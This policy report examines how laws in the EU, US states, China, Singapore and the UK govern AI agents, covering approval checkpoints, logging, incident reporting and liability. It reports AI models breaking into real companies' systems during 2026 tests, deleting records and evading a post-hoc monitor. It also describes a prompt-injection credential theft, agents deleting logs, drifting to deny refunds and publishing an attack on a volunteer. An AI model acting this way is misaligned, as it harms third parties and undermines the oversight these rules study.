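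The third row probably better describes how reviewers in many offices would behave. They have other work and can stop checking without deciding to, since five seconds is enough to click a button.

### Should checkpoints cover only irreversible or costly actions?

Supporters of approval can fairly reply that this calculation weights every error equally, while checkpoints are meant to stop the serious ones. Suppose a mistake in a call that needs approval costs £2,000 on average, because the company has chosen those calls well, and any other mistake costs £5. The day's errors would then cost £20,095 without approval and £4,095 with it. Reviewers would prevent about 80% of the loss while stopping only 28% of the errors.

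Narrower checkpoints also give reviewers more time for each request. In its study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible calls needed approval, the 50 agents would generate 160 requests a day. Spending three minutes on each, long enough to open the invoice or read the policy's exclusions, would take reviewers eight hours in total. The estimate relies on an AI model's classification of individual calls, often with little information about what happened next, and a payments company would surely have a higher share of irreversible calls than a software company.

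This seems to be the right general approach, but it depends on identifying the dangerous actions in advance. If just one of the 19 unreviewed errors turns out to cost £2,000 instead of £5, the remaining loss rises by almost half, to £6,090. Some actions are easy to misjudge:

- **Reading** a web page changes nothing, but it may expose the agent to a prompt injection that affects everything it does afterwards.
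- **Small payments** can add up. An agent that needs approval above £100 could make 20 payments of £90. The EU's cumulative limit on small payments deals with this problem, and a company could set a similar limit for its agents.
- **Sharing data** may cost nothing at the time but is hard to undo.
- **A poor choice** early in a task can look perfectly reasonable by the time the agent asks for approval to pay.

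Companies can reduce approval requests without giving up control. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, where it could work freely within fixed limits, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. People then mainly had to approve actions outside those limits.

Software can also review actions. Anthropic built an automatic checker for Claude Code and tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, close to the 20% miss rate assumed for the human reviewers above. Reviewing many actions doesn't make it less accurate, but it may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. It is therefore better used to select actions for human review than to replace human reviewers for the most serious actions.

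A person can also approve the limits instead of each action. In a payroll system described by IMDA, the human resources director issues an authorisation before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The agent can then pay hundreds of people without further approval. An error within the limits, such as paying two employees each other's bonuses, would still go through unless another check caught it.

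For the insurance assistant, two checkpoints would cover most of the danger. Before sending the claims history to a comparison site, the assistant would name the site and ask the driver to approve. Before accepting the insurer's terms, it would ask again, showing the price, the excess and the main exclusions together, including whether the policy covers commuting. The driver's bank may then ask for a fingerprint to confirm the payment, but the driver should already have seen what the money is for.

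## What must be monitored and reported once an agent is running?

Most companies that run AI agents have no AI-specific duty to monitor them or to report their mistakes. Developers of the most advanced models must already report serious incidents in the EU and California, but only very grave ones count. From December 2027, the EU will add logging, monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment agents. Elsewhere, deployers mostly have advice, and their binding deadlines come from data protection and cybersecurity law. When models entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, no AI law clearly required their developers to tell anyone.

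### What an agent's log has to show

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically in a log throughout their lifetime. The log must help people notice when a system has become risky or may have undergone a substantial modification, and it must support monitoring after sale.

The article specifies what a log must contain only for biometric identification. For the recruitment agent described earlier, a useful log would record each tool call, the CVs the agent read, its ranking, and the saved notes it used. Without the notes, an investigator could see that an applicant had dropped from 10th place to 60th, but not that the agent had begun to mark down applicants for gaps in employment. The European standard that will cover logging was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, so vendors have had little detail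 to guide their designs.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. If the vendor hosts the agent, it will hold most of the records. If the model runs on a third company's servers, neither the vendor nor the retailer may control the record of the model's inputs and outputs, so the vendor should secure access to it by contract.

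Six months is a short time to keep logs for an agent that changes slowly. Suppose the recruitment agent starts saving notes in April and someone notices the unfair rankings the following January. A retailer that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the April entries in October, losing the evidence of how the problem began. But keeping everything for years is also a poor solution, because the logs contain applicants' personal data, which data protection law does not allow companies to keep longer than they need. The vendor could delete the CVs and keep monthly figures on how the agent ranked different groups.

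### Who has to watch a high-risk agent

Under Article 26, the retailer must monitor the recruitment agent according to the vendor's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay.

Article 72 gives the vendor a wider task. Throughout the agent's lifetime, the vendor must actively collect and analyse data on its performance, including data from customers, and check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the vendor must also examine how the agent interacts with other AI systems. One shop might see nothing odd in 30 rejected applicants, but a vendor with 200 such customers could notice that, across all of them, the agent rejects parents who are returning to work.

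This duty is the EU's most direct response to the weakness of testing before sale, because someone must keep checking the system once it is in use. But it covers only high-risk systems. The phone assistant that renews car insurance is probably not one, so its maker would not have to find out how many drivers end up with unsuitable policies.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

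- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If the provider does not have all the facts by then, it can send an incomplete report first.

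If the recruitment agent systematically rejected applicants who mentioned a pregnancy, that would probably be a serious incident, because EU law prohibits such discrimination. The retailer would have to tell the vendor immediately, and the vendor would have up to 15 days to report it. If the agent sent 200 applicants the wrong interview time, Article 73 would not require anyone to report it.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can be difficult with an agent that has a memory, because the agent may change itself with every task. The provider should therefore save a copy of the agent's memory, instructions and tools as soon as it suspects an incident.

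The report may go to a different authority when one company develops both the model and the agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of this year's amendments, generally puts the AI Office in charge of such agents, including those built on a model from another company in the same group. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against such an agent, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

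The amended *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act containing Articles 12, 19 and 26 until December 2027 at the earliest. Articles 72 and 73 are outside that part, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates them to 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk are also postponed, so the recruitment vendor probably owes no Article 73 report until December 2027.

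The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in 2025, before the postponement. The draft clarifies what counts as a serious incident and how the duty fits with reporting rules in other EU laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### Developers of advanced models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has issued a template for these reports, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection matters because a developer that expects a report to be used against it has a reason to decide that an incident was not serious.

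The Code of Practice gives its signatories firmer deadlines for a first report: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of incident:

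- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The clause excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours for incidents defined much as they are in California.

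New York's deadline is stricter, but the definition of a reportable incident matters more for ordinary agents because their mistakes would rarely be serious enough to qualify in either state.

### Advice and general law in China, Singapore and the UK

Item 10 of China's Implementation Opinions calls for routinely detecting risks from agents and intervening when those risks appear. It does not specify what a company must record, how often it must check or when it must tell the authorities.

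China's cybersecurity rules are much more specific. Network operators, a term that covers most companies running online services, must keep network logs for at least six months. Since November 2025 they have also had to report larger cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. These rules would require a report if an agent leaked the personal data of more than a million people, but not if it bought thousands of drivers the wrong insurance, because that is not a cybersecurity incident.

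Singapore's voluntary IMDA framework best explains how a deployer might monitor an agent day to day. It recommends deciding in advance which events should raise an alert and what should happen next. If the agent at the travel insurer described earlier tried to open the file of a customer who had made no claim, the insurer could pause it until someone investigated. An unusually slow claim could wait for a weekly review. The framework also suggests prioritizing the logging of risky actions, such as payments and changes to records, and continuing to test agents after launch.

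Binding deadlines in Singapore come from other rules, which cover incidents an agent could cause. A company must notify the data protection regulator within three days of concluding that a data breach is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people. Banks must tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore about a serious system failure or security incident within one hour of discovering it.

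The UK's CMA advises businesses to correct an agent's mistakes quickly, and how quickly they can do so depends on how much of the agent's work they check. Suppose the online shoe shop's agent gives a wrong answer in 2% of conversations. A manager who reads 50 random conversations a week has a 64% chance of finding a wrong answer in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. The manager would probably find the costly mistakes sooner by reading only conversations in which the agent refused a refund, since that is where they occur.

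The ICO's January report on agents also mentions monitoring and auditing. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the ICO thinks these controls, along with permissions and authentication, could help companies comply with data protection law. None of this requires the shoe shop to report a wrongly refused refund to anyone.

By contrast, if the travel company's agent leaks personal data, for example by putting one customer's passport number in another customer's booking, the company must report the leak to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the customer whose data was leaked.

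| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | Serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
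| California: SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer, to the state | Much as in California | 72 hours |
| UK: data protection law | Controller, to the ICO | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
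| Singapore: data protection law | Organisation, to the data protection regulator | Breach that risks significant harm or affects at least 500 people | 3 days after assessing it |
| China: cybersecurity incident rules | Network operator, normally to the provincial internet regulator | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Usually 4 hours |

### The cyber agencies' advice

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026; Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance is advisory and creates no duty to report anything. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

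The agencies want operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory use, decisions and changes to its permissions, not just its inputs and outputs. They also recommend software that raises an alarm or pauses the agent when its behaviour departs from a normal pattern.

One of their scenarios shows why a complete log may not be enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log records every action correctly, but under the trusted agent's name, so nobody is alarmed. To notice the fraud, the company would need to compare the payments with something outside the agent's own records, such as the orders staff placed.

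In another scenario, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. These are good rules for any company, since every other monitoring duty is much less useful if an agent can erase its own records.

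The volume of records is a practical problem. The company with 50 agents in the earlier example would log 20,000 tool calls a day, or about 3.6 million in six months, not counting the model's written reasoning. The agencies acknowledge that much of this material is repetitive and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so they recommend combining automated analysis with human review.

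The guidance also recommends that organisations prepare and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack on an agent. It is probably the best official checklist available for a company with no legal duty to monitor its agents. Following all of it would be expensive, so a shop with one customer service agent could reasonably start with the logs, the alerts and the limits on deletion.

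### When tests reached real systems

The best evidence on how well companies monitor agents comes from accidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026, including the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that the EU's AI Office has asked about. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

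According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own cases the access was a mistake.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run. Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

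The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test records had missed a set of records that included it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. Simple filters picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

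One of the best-equipped AI companies took about seven months to notice that its model had broken into real systems. It could find the incident only because it had the records. A typical deployer keeps far fewer records and has nobody to search them. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so even a 72-hour limit would have had no effect until August. Reporting requirements are therefore much less useful unless companies must also look for incidents.

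Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one monitor that reviews records afterwards missed the most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. This supports the cyber agencies' advice to use several independent monitors and to compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions.

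### Did any law require a report?

California's law was already in force and covers large AI developers, but it probably did not require reports of these incidents. None is known to have killed or injured anyone, and the damage appears to have been far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law's deception clause probably does not cover Anthropic's cases if, as the company found, the models concealed nothing. The clause is harder to rule out for OpenAI's models, although breaking out of a test environment is not by itself deception of the developer. New York's law had not taken effect, and its definition is similar, so it would probably not have required a report either.

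The EU's reporting duty for models with systemic risk more plausibly applies. Entering another company's systems could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline. But Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned trials, and these models reached the real world by accident.

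A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, although the Code's commitments extend to development. The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may settle the question. Article 73's reporting duty does not apply, because the models were not high-risk systems and the duty has no practical effect yet.

Data protection law may have required the affected organisations to report the incidents. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. If the company was subject to British or EU law and the breach put people at risk, it had to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and it may have needed Anthropic to tell it. Anthropic has notified all the affected organisations, but it is hard to find a provision in these AI laws that clearly required it to.

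Anthropic has also voluntarily given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. The public may learn more from this than from a confidential report to a regulator, but another developer could decline such an investigation.

### The UK enquiries

The British government had begun looking into the OpenAI incident by 22 July, the day after the company's disclosure (Koopman, 2026, *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack*).

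The ICO's enquiries, which it confirmed on 8 October, extend to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for safety, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). The ICO's concerns included reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems.

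The ICO can find a breach of data protection law only if the incidents involved personal data and British law applied to whoever was responsible for that data. A model that entered a system without accessing personal data might raise serious safety concerns and still be outside the ICO's remit.

These enquiries are less formal than an investigation, such as the one the ICO has opened into xAI's Grok chatbot. Stan said in October that the Grok investigation was still under way. By early December 2026, the ICO had announced no finding or penalty over the agent tests.

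## Where do technology-neutral rules fail to reach open-ended agents?

Technology-neutral rules cover most of the harm that a company's agent can do, but they often help the customer only after the harm has happened. They work worst when several companies each control part of an action, or when a person runs an agent at home and no company deploys it. In the insurance errand, the best protection in the UK and the EU comes from an ordinary rule that a policy must match the customer's stated needs, but the assistant states those needs and can get them wrong.

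### The regulators' case

The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. It prefers principles and outcomes to detailed rules, so that firms can adapt as the technology changes. In July, its Mills Review of how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030 recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

General rules also make it hard for companies to blame their software. The DRCF paper of March 2026 rules out "my agent did it" as a defence. Some of the firms consulted for it cited a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal needed no AI law to reject the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

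China has published more rules and guidelines on agents than most countries, but its courts also rely on general law. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for judges in AI disputes. According to the court's announcement (2026), China has no dedicated AI law, so the guidance draws on existing statutes such as the Civil Code.

Defenders of technology-neutral rules also argue that rules written for agents would date quickly, and the EU's AI Act gives them an example. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise its cybersecurity article for listing threats such as data poisoning but not prompt injection, which is now one of the main dangers for agents. Although that list is out of date, the article's general duty to resist manipulation by outsiders probably covers prompt injection.

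UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, warned against premature regulation and asked supervisors to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Open-ended agents raise at least five such points.

### An agent with no fixed purpose

Data protection law requires a specified purpose for using personal data, but an AI personal assistant's purpose is whatever its user wants next. The assistant might read an email about a hospital appointment to move a meeting, save a note, and three months later use that note to fill in a life insurance application. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that such an agent has no single original purpose against which to judge later uses.

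They find a similar problem with the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no correct answer to measure its decisions against.

A good reply is to attach the purpose to each task instead of to the agent. Moving a meeting and applying for insurance are then separate purposes, and the supplier needs a justification for using the note in both. Financial regulation already ties authorisation to the activity in this way.

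It is hard to notice when a conversation moves from one activity to another. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* reports that the FCA is still considering whether some AI services are starting to resemble regulated advice or distribution. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, adds that the personal context a model holds can make the legal question harder. "Which of these policies is cheapest?" sounds like a request for information, but the answer may amount to a recommendation if the model has details of the user's debts, health and commute.

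### Lawful steps that add up to harm

Suppose three petrol stations in a town each tell an agent to set profitable prices. Every hour, each agent lawfully checks the other stations' prices and adjusts its own. After a month, all three stations charge 8p a litre more, though nobody agreed to anything.

The DRCF paper cites experiments in which language-model agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. All the evidence comes from simulations, so it is unclear how often this would happen in real markets. Competition law would be poorly suited to preventing it, because the law mainly bans agreements and coordinated conduct.

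British law can address this, but slowly. The CMA can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving that any company broke the law. An investigation can take more than a year, and the town's drivers would not get their 8p back. But a rule written for agents would not obviously do better. Banning agents from checking competitors' prices, for instance, would also stop them from undercutting those prices.

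According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the EU's Code of Practice for AI models acknowledges that agents can cause harm together even when no single output is harmful. But it does not explain what a model developer should do about this, or whether the developer is responsible.

### Drift without a modification

Suppose a hotel chain's agent saves notes on how it settles complaints. Guests who accept a voucher stop writing in, so the agent offers vouchers more often. In January it gives cash to 80% of guests entitled to a refund, but by June it does so for only 30%, although nobody has updated it.

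Product rules handle changes in an agent's behaviour at runtime badly because they usually need an event to trigger them, such as a substantial modification under EU rules or a phone upgrade under Chinese rules. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on such changes.

General consumer law handles changes in an agent much better. The hotel owes a refund in June for the same reason as in January, regardless of when or why the agent changed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a guest who received a voucher instead of cash.

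General consumer law is weak on detection here because each guest sees one voucher and may think it is normal. Only someone who compares the months would notice the fall from 80% to 30%, and the law doesn't expressly require the hotel to make that comparison.

### Many companies, one action

Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page. An agent browsing for its user followed them, stole the user's login details and sent them to an outside server. The attacker is most to blame but may be impossible to find. The model's developer could have trained it to resist such instructions. The agent's supplier could have kept passwords away from the browser, and the browser tool's maker could have filtered out hidden text. The user could have refused to share the passwords. The DRCF calls this spread of responsibility across several parties the "many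 hands problem".

Defenders can reply that courts have long divided responsibility among several parties. As in the shoe shop example, a customer can often claim from the seller, which can then pursue its suppliers.

The Chinese guidance shows how this might work for AI. After an accident in a car with driver assistance, the driver, manufacturer and seller pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to separate, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). In copyright cases, liability should match each company's control and duty of care, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A developer that denies infringement must also produce evidence about how it trained the model, because outsiders cannot obtain that evidence.

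A similar evidence rule for agents' logs would help victims a great deal. At present, someone who loses £300 might need records from three companies to prove who was at fault, and few people would go to court over that amount.

Critics see a larger gap further up the supply chain. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

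This matters most in the United States, where the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. If the courts find that nobody is liable, a government that relies on lawsuits has few other safeguards.

### Actions too fast or too final for later enforcement

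If a clinic's agent sends a patient's test results to the patient's employer, a regulator can fine the clinic a year later, but the employer will still know the results.

China Youth Daily reports that China's Supreme People's Court thinks suing afterwards works poorly for harms such as deepfakes, which are easy to cause, spread fast and are difficult to reverse. Victims can therefore ask a court for an injunction. This remedy covers only personality rights, such as reputation and likeness, and even a quick court order would come too late to stop an email that takes a second to send.

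Firms told the DRCF that agents act faster than current checks can review their actions. They suggested releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time.

The strongest argument for enforcing rules after harm occurs is deterrence, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to prevent the harm. Suppose proper checks cost £1 million and serious harm without them would bring a £5 million fine. If the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering and punishing the harm, the expected fine is £1.5 million, so the checks are worth paying for. At a 10% chance, the expected fine is £500,000, and a company that cared only about money would skip the checks.

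Deterrence depends on detection as well as the size of the fine. It works poorly on a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying, and on people who don't know that a rule exists.

### The insurance renewal in four regimes

Suppose a preinstalled phone assistant renews the driver's car insurance for less than £600 but buys a policy that excludes commuting. The table gives the main duty at each step and who bears it. "Before" marks duties that apply before the harm, even if an authority would normally check them only later. "After" marks rules that help or bind someone after the harm.

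| Step | China | Singapore | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old policy | Phone maker must pass permission tests (before) | Phone maker must protect the data (before) | Phone maker must protect the data (before) | Same as UK |
| Send the claims history | Phone maker must get separate consent (before) | Phone maker must state the purpose and get consent (before) | Phone maker needs a lawful basis and must explain the transfer (before) | Same as UK |
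| Compare and choose | Phone maker needs an insurance licence or a licensed partner (before) | Phone maker may need to register as a broker (before) | Phone maker may need authorisation; seller must match the policy to stated needs (before) | Phone maker may need to register; seller's duty as in UK (before) |
| Accept the terms | Insurer must explain exclusions or cannot rely on them (after) | Contract binds the driver unless the law of mistake applies (after) | Insurer must disclose main exclusions (before); driver can usually cancel within 14 days (after) | Same as UK |
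| Pay | Payment company applies limits under an industry convention (before) | Bank refunds some unauthorised payments under official guidelines (after) | Bank must usually get the driver's confirmation (before) | Same as UK |
| Cancel the old policy | Phone maker should keep the assistant within its authorisation, under policy guidelines (before) | Phone maker should consider a checkpoint, under voluntary guidance (before) | Phone maker must not mislead the driver about what the assistant can cancel (before) | Same as UK |

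The strictest of these rules are China's 2020 rules on online insurance, which are not about AI. They bar companies without an insurance licence from comparing policies, quoting prices or handling applications. An unlicensed phone maker whose assistant did any of these things could be in breach before the assistant had chosen a policy.

In the UK and the EU, whoever sells an insurance policy must find out what the customer needs and propose only insurance consistent with those needs. This rule is meant to stop customers from being sold the wrong cover, but it can fail when an AI assistant buys the policy for a driver. The insurer's website asks whether the driver commutes by car. The assistant doesn't know, so it picks "no", which also lowers the price. The insurer then sells a policy that fits the answers it was given, and has probably done nothing wrong.

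The phone maker may have broken the rules if it was arranging insurance, but it is not yet settled when an assistant needs authorisation. The driver faces the most immediate and certain liability, despite knowing less about the mistake than anyone else involved. British law expects consumers to take reasonable care when they answer an insurer's questions, and a careless wrong answer can reduce a later claim. Driving to work on this policy can also count as driving without insurance, which is an offence whatever the driver believed.

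In Singapore, the driver might argue that the contract was a mistake. The Court of Appeal considered such an argument in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at around 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew and upheld the trades. That approach made sense for programs that followed fixed rules, but is much harder to apply to an assistant whose choice of insurer nobody programmed.

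Chinese insurance law may give the driver the best chance of a remedy. An insurer must draw the buyer's attention to exclusions and explain them clearly, or the exclusions have no effect. If the assistant saw the explanation but the driver did not, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. A ruling for the driver would give insurers a strong reason to make sure a person reads the exclusions, even without a new rule about agents.

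### If the driver installs the agent at home

Now suppose the driver downloads a free open-source agent and runs it on a home computer. The driver connects the agent to a language model and gives the agent the passwords for an email account and a comparison site. The agent then buys the same unsuitable policy.

This hobby is no longer unusual. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) credits the open-source project OpenClaw with bringing agents to public attention earlier that year.

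Many of the duties in the table disappear because no company deploys the agent:

- **Product checks.** China's phone licence and app store checks do not reach a home computer.
- **Data protection.** The laws in all four places exempt people who handle data for their own personal or household purposes. The exemption would not cover an agent that publishes other people's data online.
- **Consumer and financial law.** Consumer law applies to businesses, and nobody needs a licence to buy insurance for themselves.
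- **The AI Act.** Its duties for deployers do not apply to private, non-professional use. Free open-source systems are also outside the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or have transparency duties.
- **Singapore's framework.** It gives advice only to organisations.

The insurer, the comparison site and the bank still have their duties, and the model's developer keeps some control unless the model also runs on the driver's computer.

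The volunteers who wrote the code may not be liable to the driver. Under the Chinese guidance, courts can find people not liable if they provide code free as open source and disclose its functions and security risks (People's Court Daily, *以人为本智能向善*, 2026). Shen explains in 央视新闻 that this is because they charge nothing and cannot control what others do with the code. This provision is in the guidance's section on intellectual property, so it is unclear how far it extends to other losses. The EU's new product liability rules also exclude free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

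There is a good case for these exemptions. If volunteers had to pay for every mistake made with their code, many would stop publishing it. People who build their own tools have also always taken more risk than people who buy finished products. For example, someone who writes a faulty spreadsheet to plan their taxes can't blame whoever invented spreadsheets.

This reasoning is less convincing when the agent harms someone else. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026 an agent using OpenClaw wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Defamation law can cover such an article, but the victim must first identify who was running the agent and then show that this person is responsible for the article.

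Most of the duties apply again if the driver is a self-employed courier who uses the same agent to deal with customers, because the courier is running a business and has to comply with consumer and data protection law. The software is the same, and the courier may be no better at supervising it than the private driver was.

### Missing rules and weak rules

These gaps have different causes, so they need different remedies.

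| Kind of gap | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody has to test or monitor a private person's own agent | New legislation |
| Voluntary rule | Singapore's advice on checkpoints | Compulsion, or contracts that require it |
| Not yet in force | EU duties for high-risk systems; China's mandatory security standard for agent applications | Time, if the dates hold |
| Hard to enforce | Refunds that a hotel's agent quietly replaces with vouchers | Better records, more inspectors, a duty to monitor |

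The law already bars the hotel from withholding refunds, for instance, although critics sometimes treat all four cases as proof that no law applies. Another ban would achieve nothing, but requiring the hotel to keep monthly refund figures might help.

China's November industry pact is voluntary but easy to mistake for binding rules, because its eight areas, including security, user protection and trust between agents, cover much of what a statute might. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the pact's 20 founders, and a research institute under the industry ministry leads the group.

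British checks before launch also depend partly on companies' goodwill. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes a November letter in which the regulators told ministers that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

### Proposals that would bind individual actions

Several proposals would apply at the moment an agent acts, so they would work even if its model, settings or memory had changed since launch.

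Some firms want companies to run know-your-agent checks, which would verify an agent before they deal with it and identify the organisation that answers for it. The DRCF calls this organisation the "issuer of record". Under such checks, the driver's insurer would accept an application only if the agent could prove who issued it and what the driver had authorised. China's identity codes could prove who issued the agent, but not what the driver had authorised.

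Such checks would also cover home-installed agents, because the insurer applies them regardless of who deployed the software. But they would be expensive for small companies. A £200,000 system, for example, would cost £2 per customer for an insurer with 100,000 customers and £40 for one with 5,000. A home-installed agent also has no issuer unless the driver can register as one. If drivers can't register, insurers and banks would in effect decide which software people may use.

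Firms also suggested that agents should ask for consent again during a long task. This would help if an agent were about to use an old permission for something new, such as cancelling a policy. But it would also lead to more requests, which people often approve too readily. The DRCF paper suggests that controls on what data an agent can access would reduce the number of requests.

Another idea from industry is software that tracks each company's duties and automatically stops the agent when something goes wrong. It would be fast enough to act between two tool calls, but stopping the agent halfway through the insurance errand could leave the driver uninsured. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a shutdown and pay for false alarms.

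O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on 30 November the FCA set out good and poor practice for firms and called for clear limits on agents. Like payment limits, such limits are cheap and quick but can also block useful actions.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and AI Office guidance to explain how the AI Act's duties apply to agents, which would be quicker than amending the Act. But the standards would cover high-risk systems and the guidance would cover the most capable models, so neither would do much about an ordinary insurance purchase.

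Loosemore, a critic of the British government's slow response, is concerned about agents that may soon claim benefits or fill in tax forms for people. No senior minister or official appears to have published a position on this. A mistake in a claim or tax form could be harder to put right than a bad purchase, because a citizen cannot switch to another tax authority.

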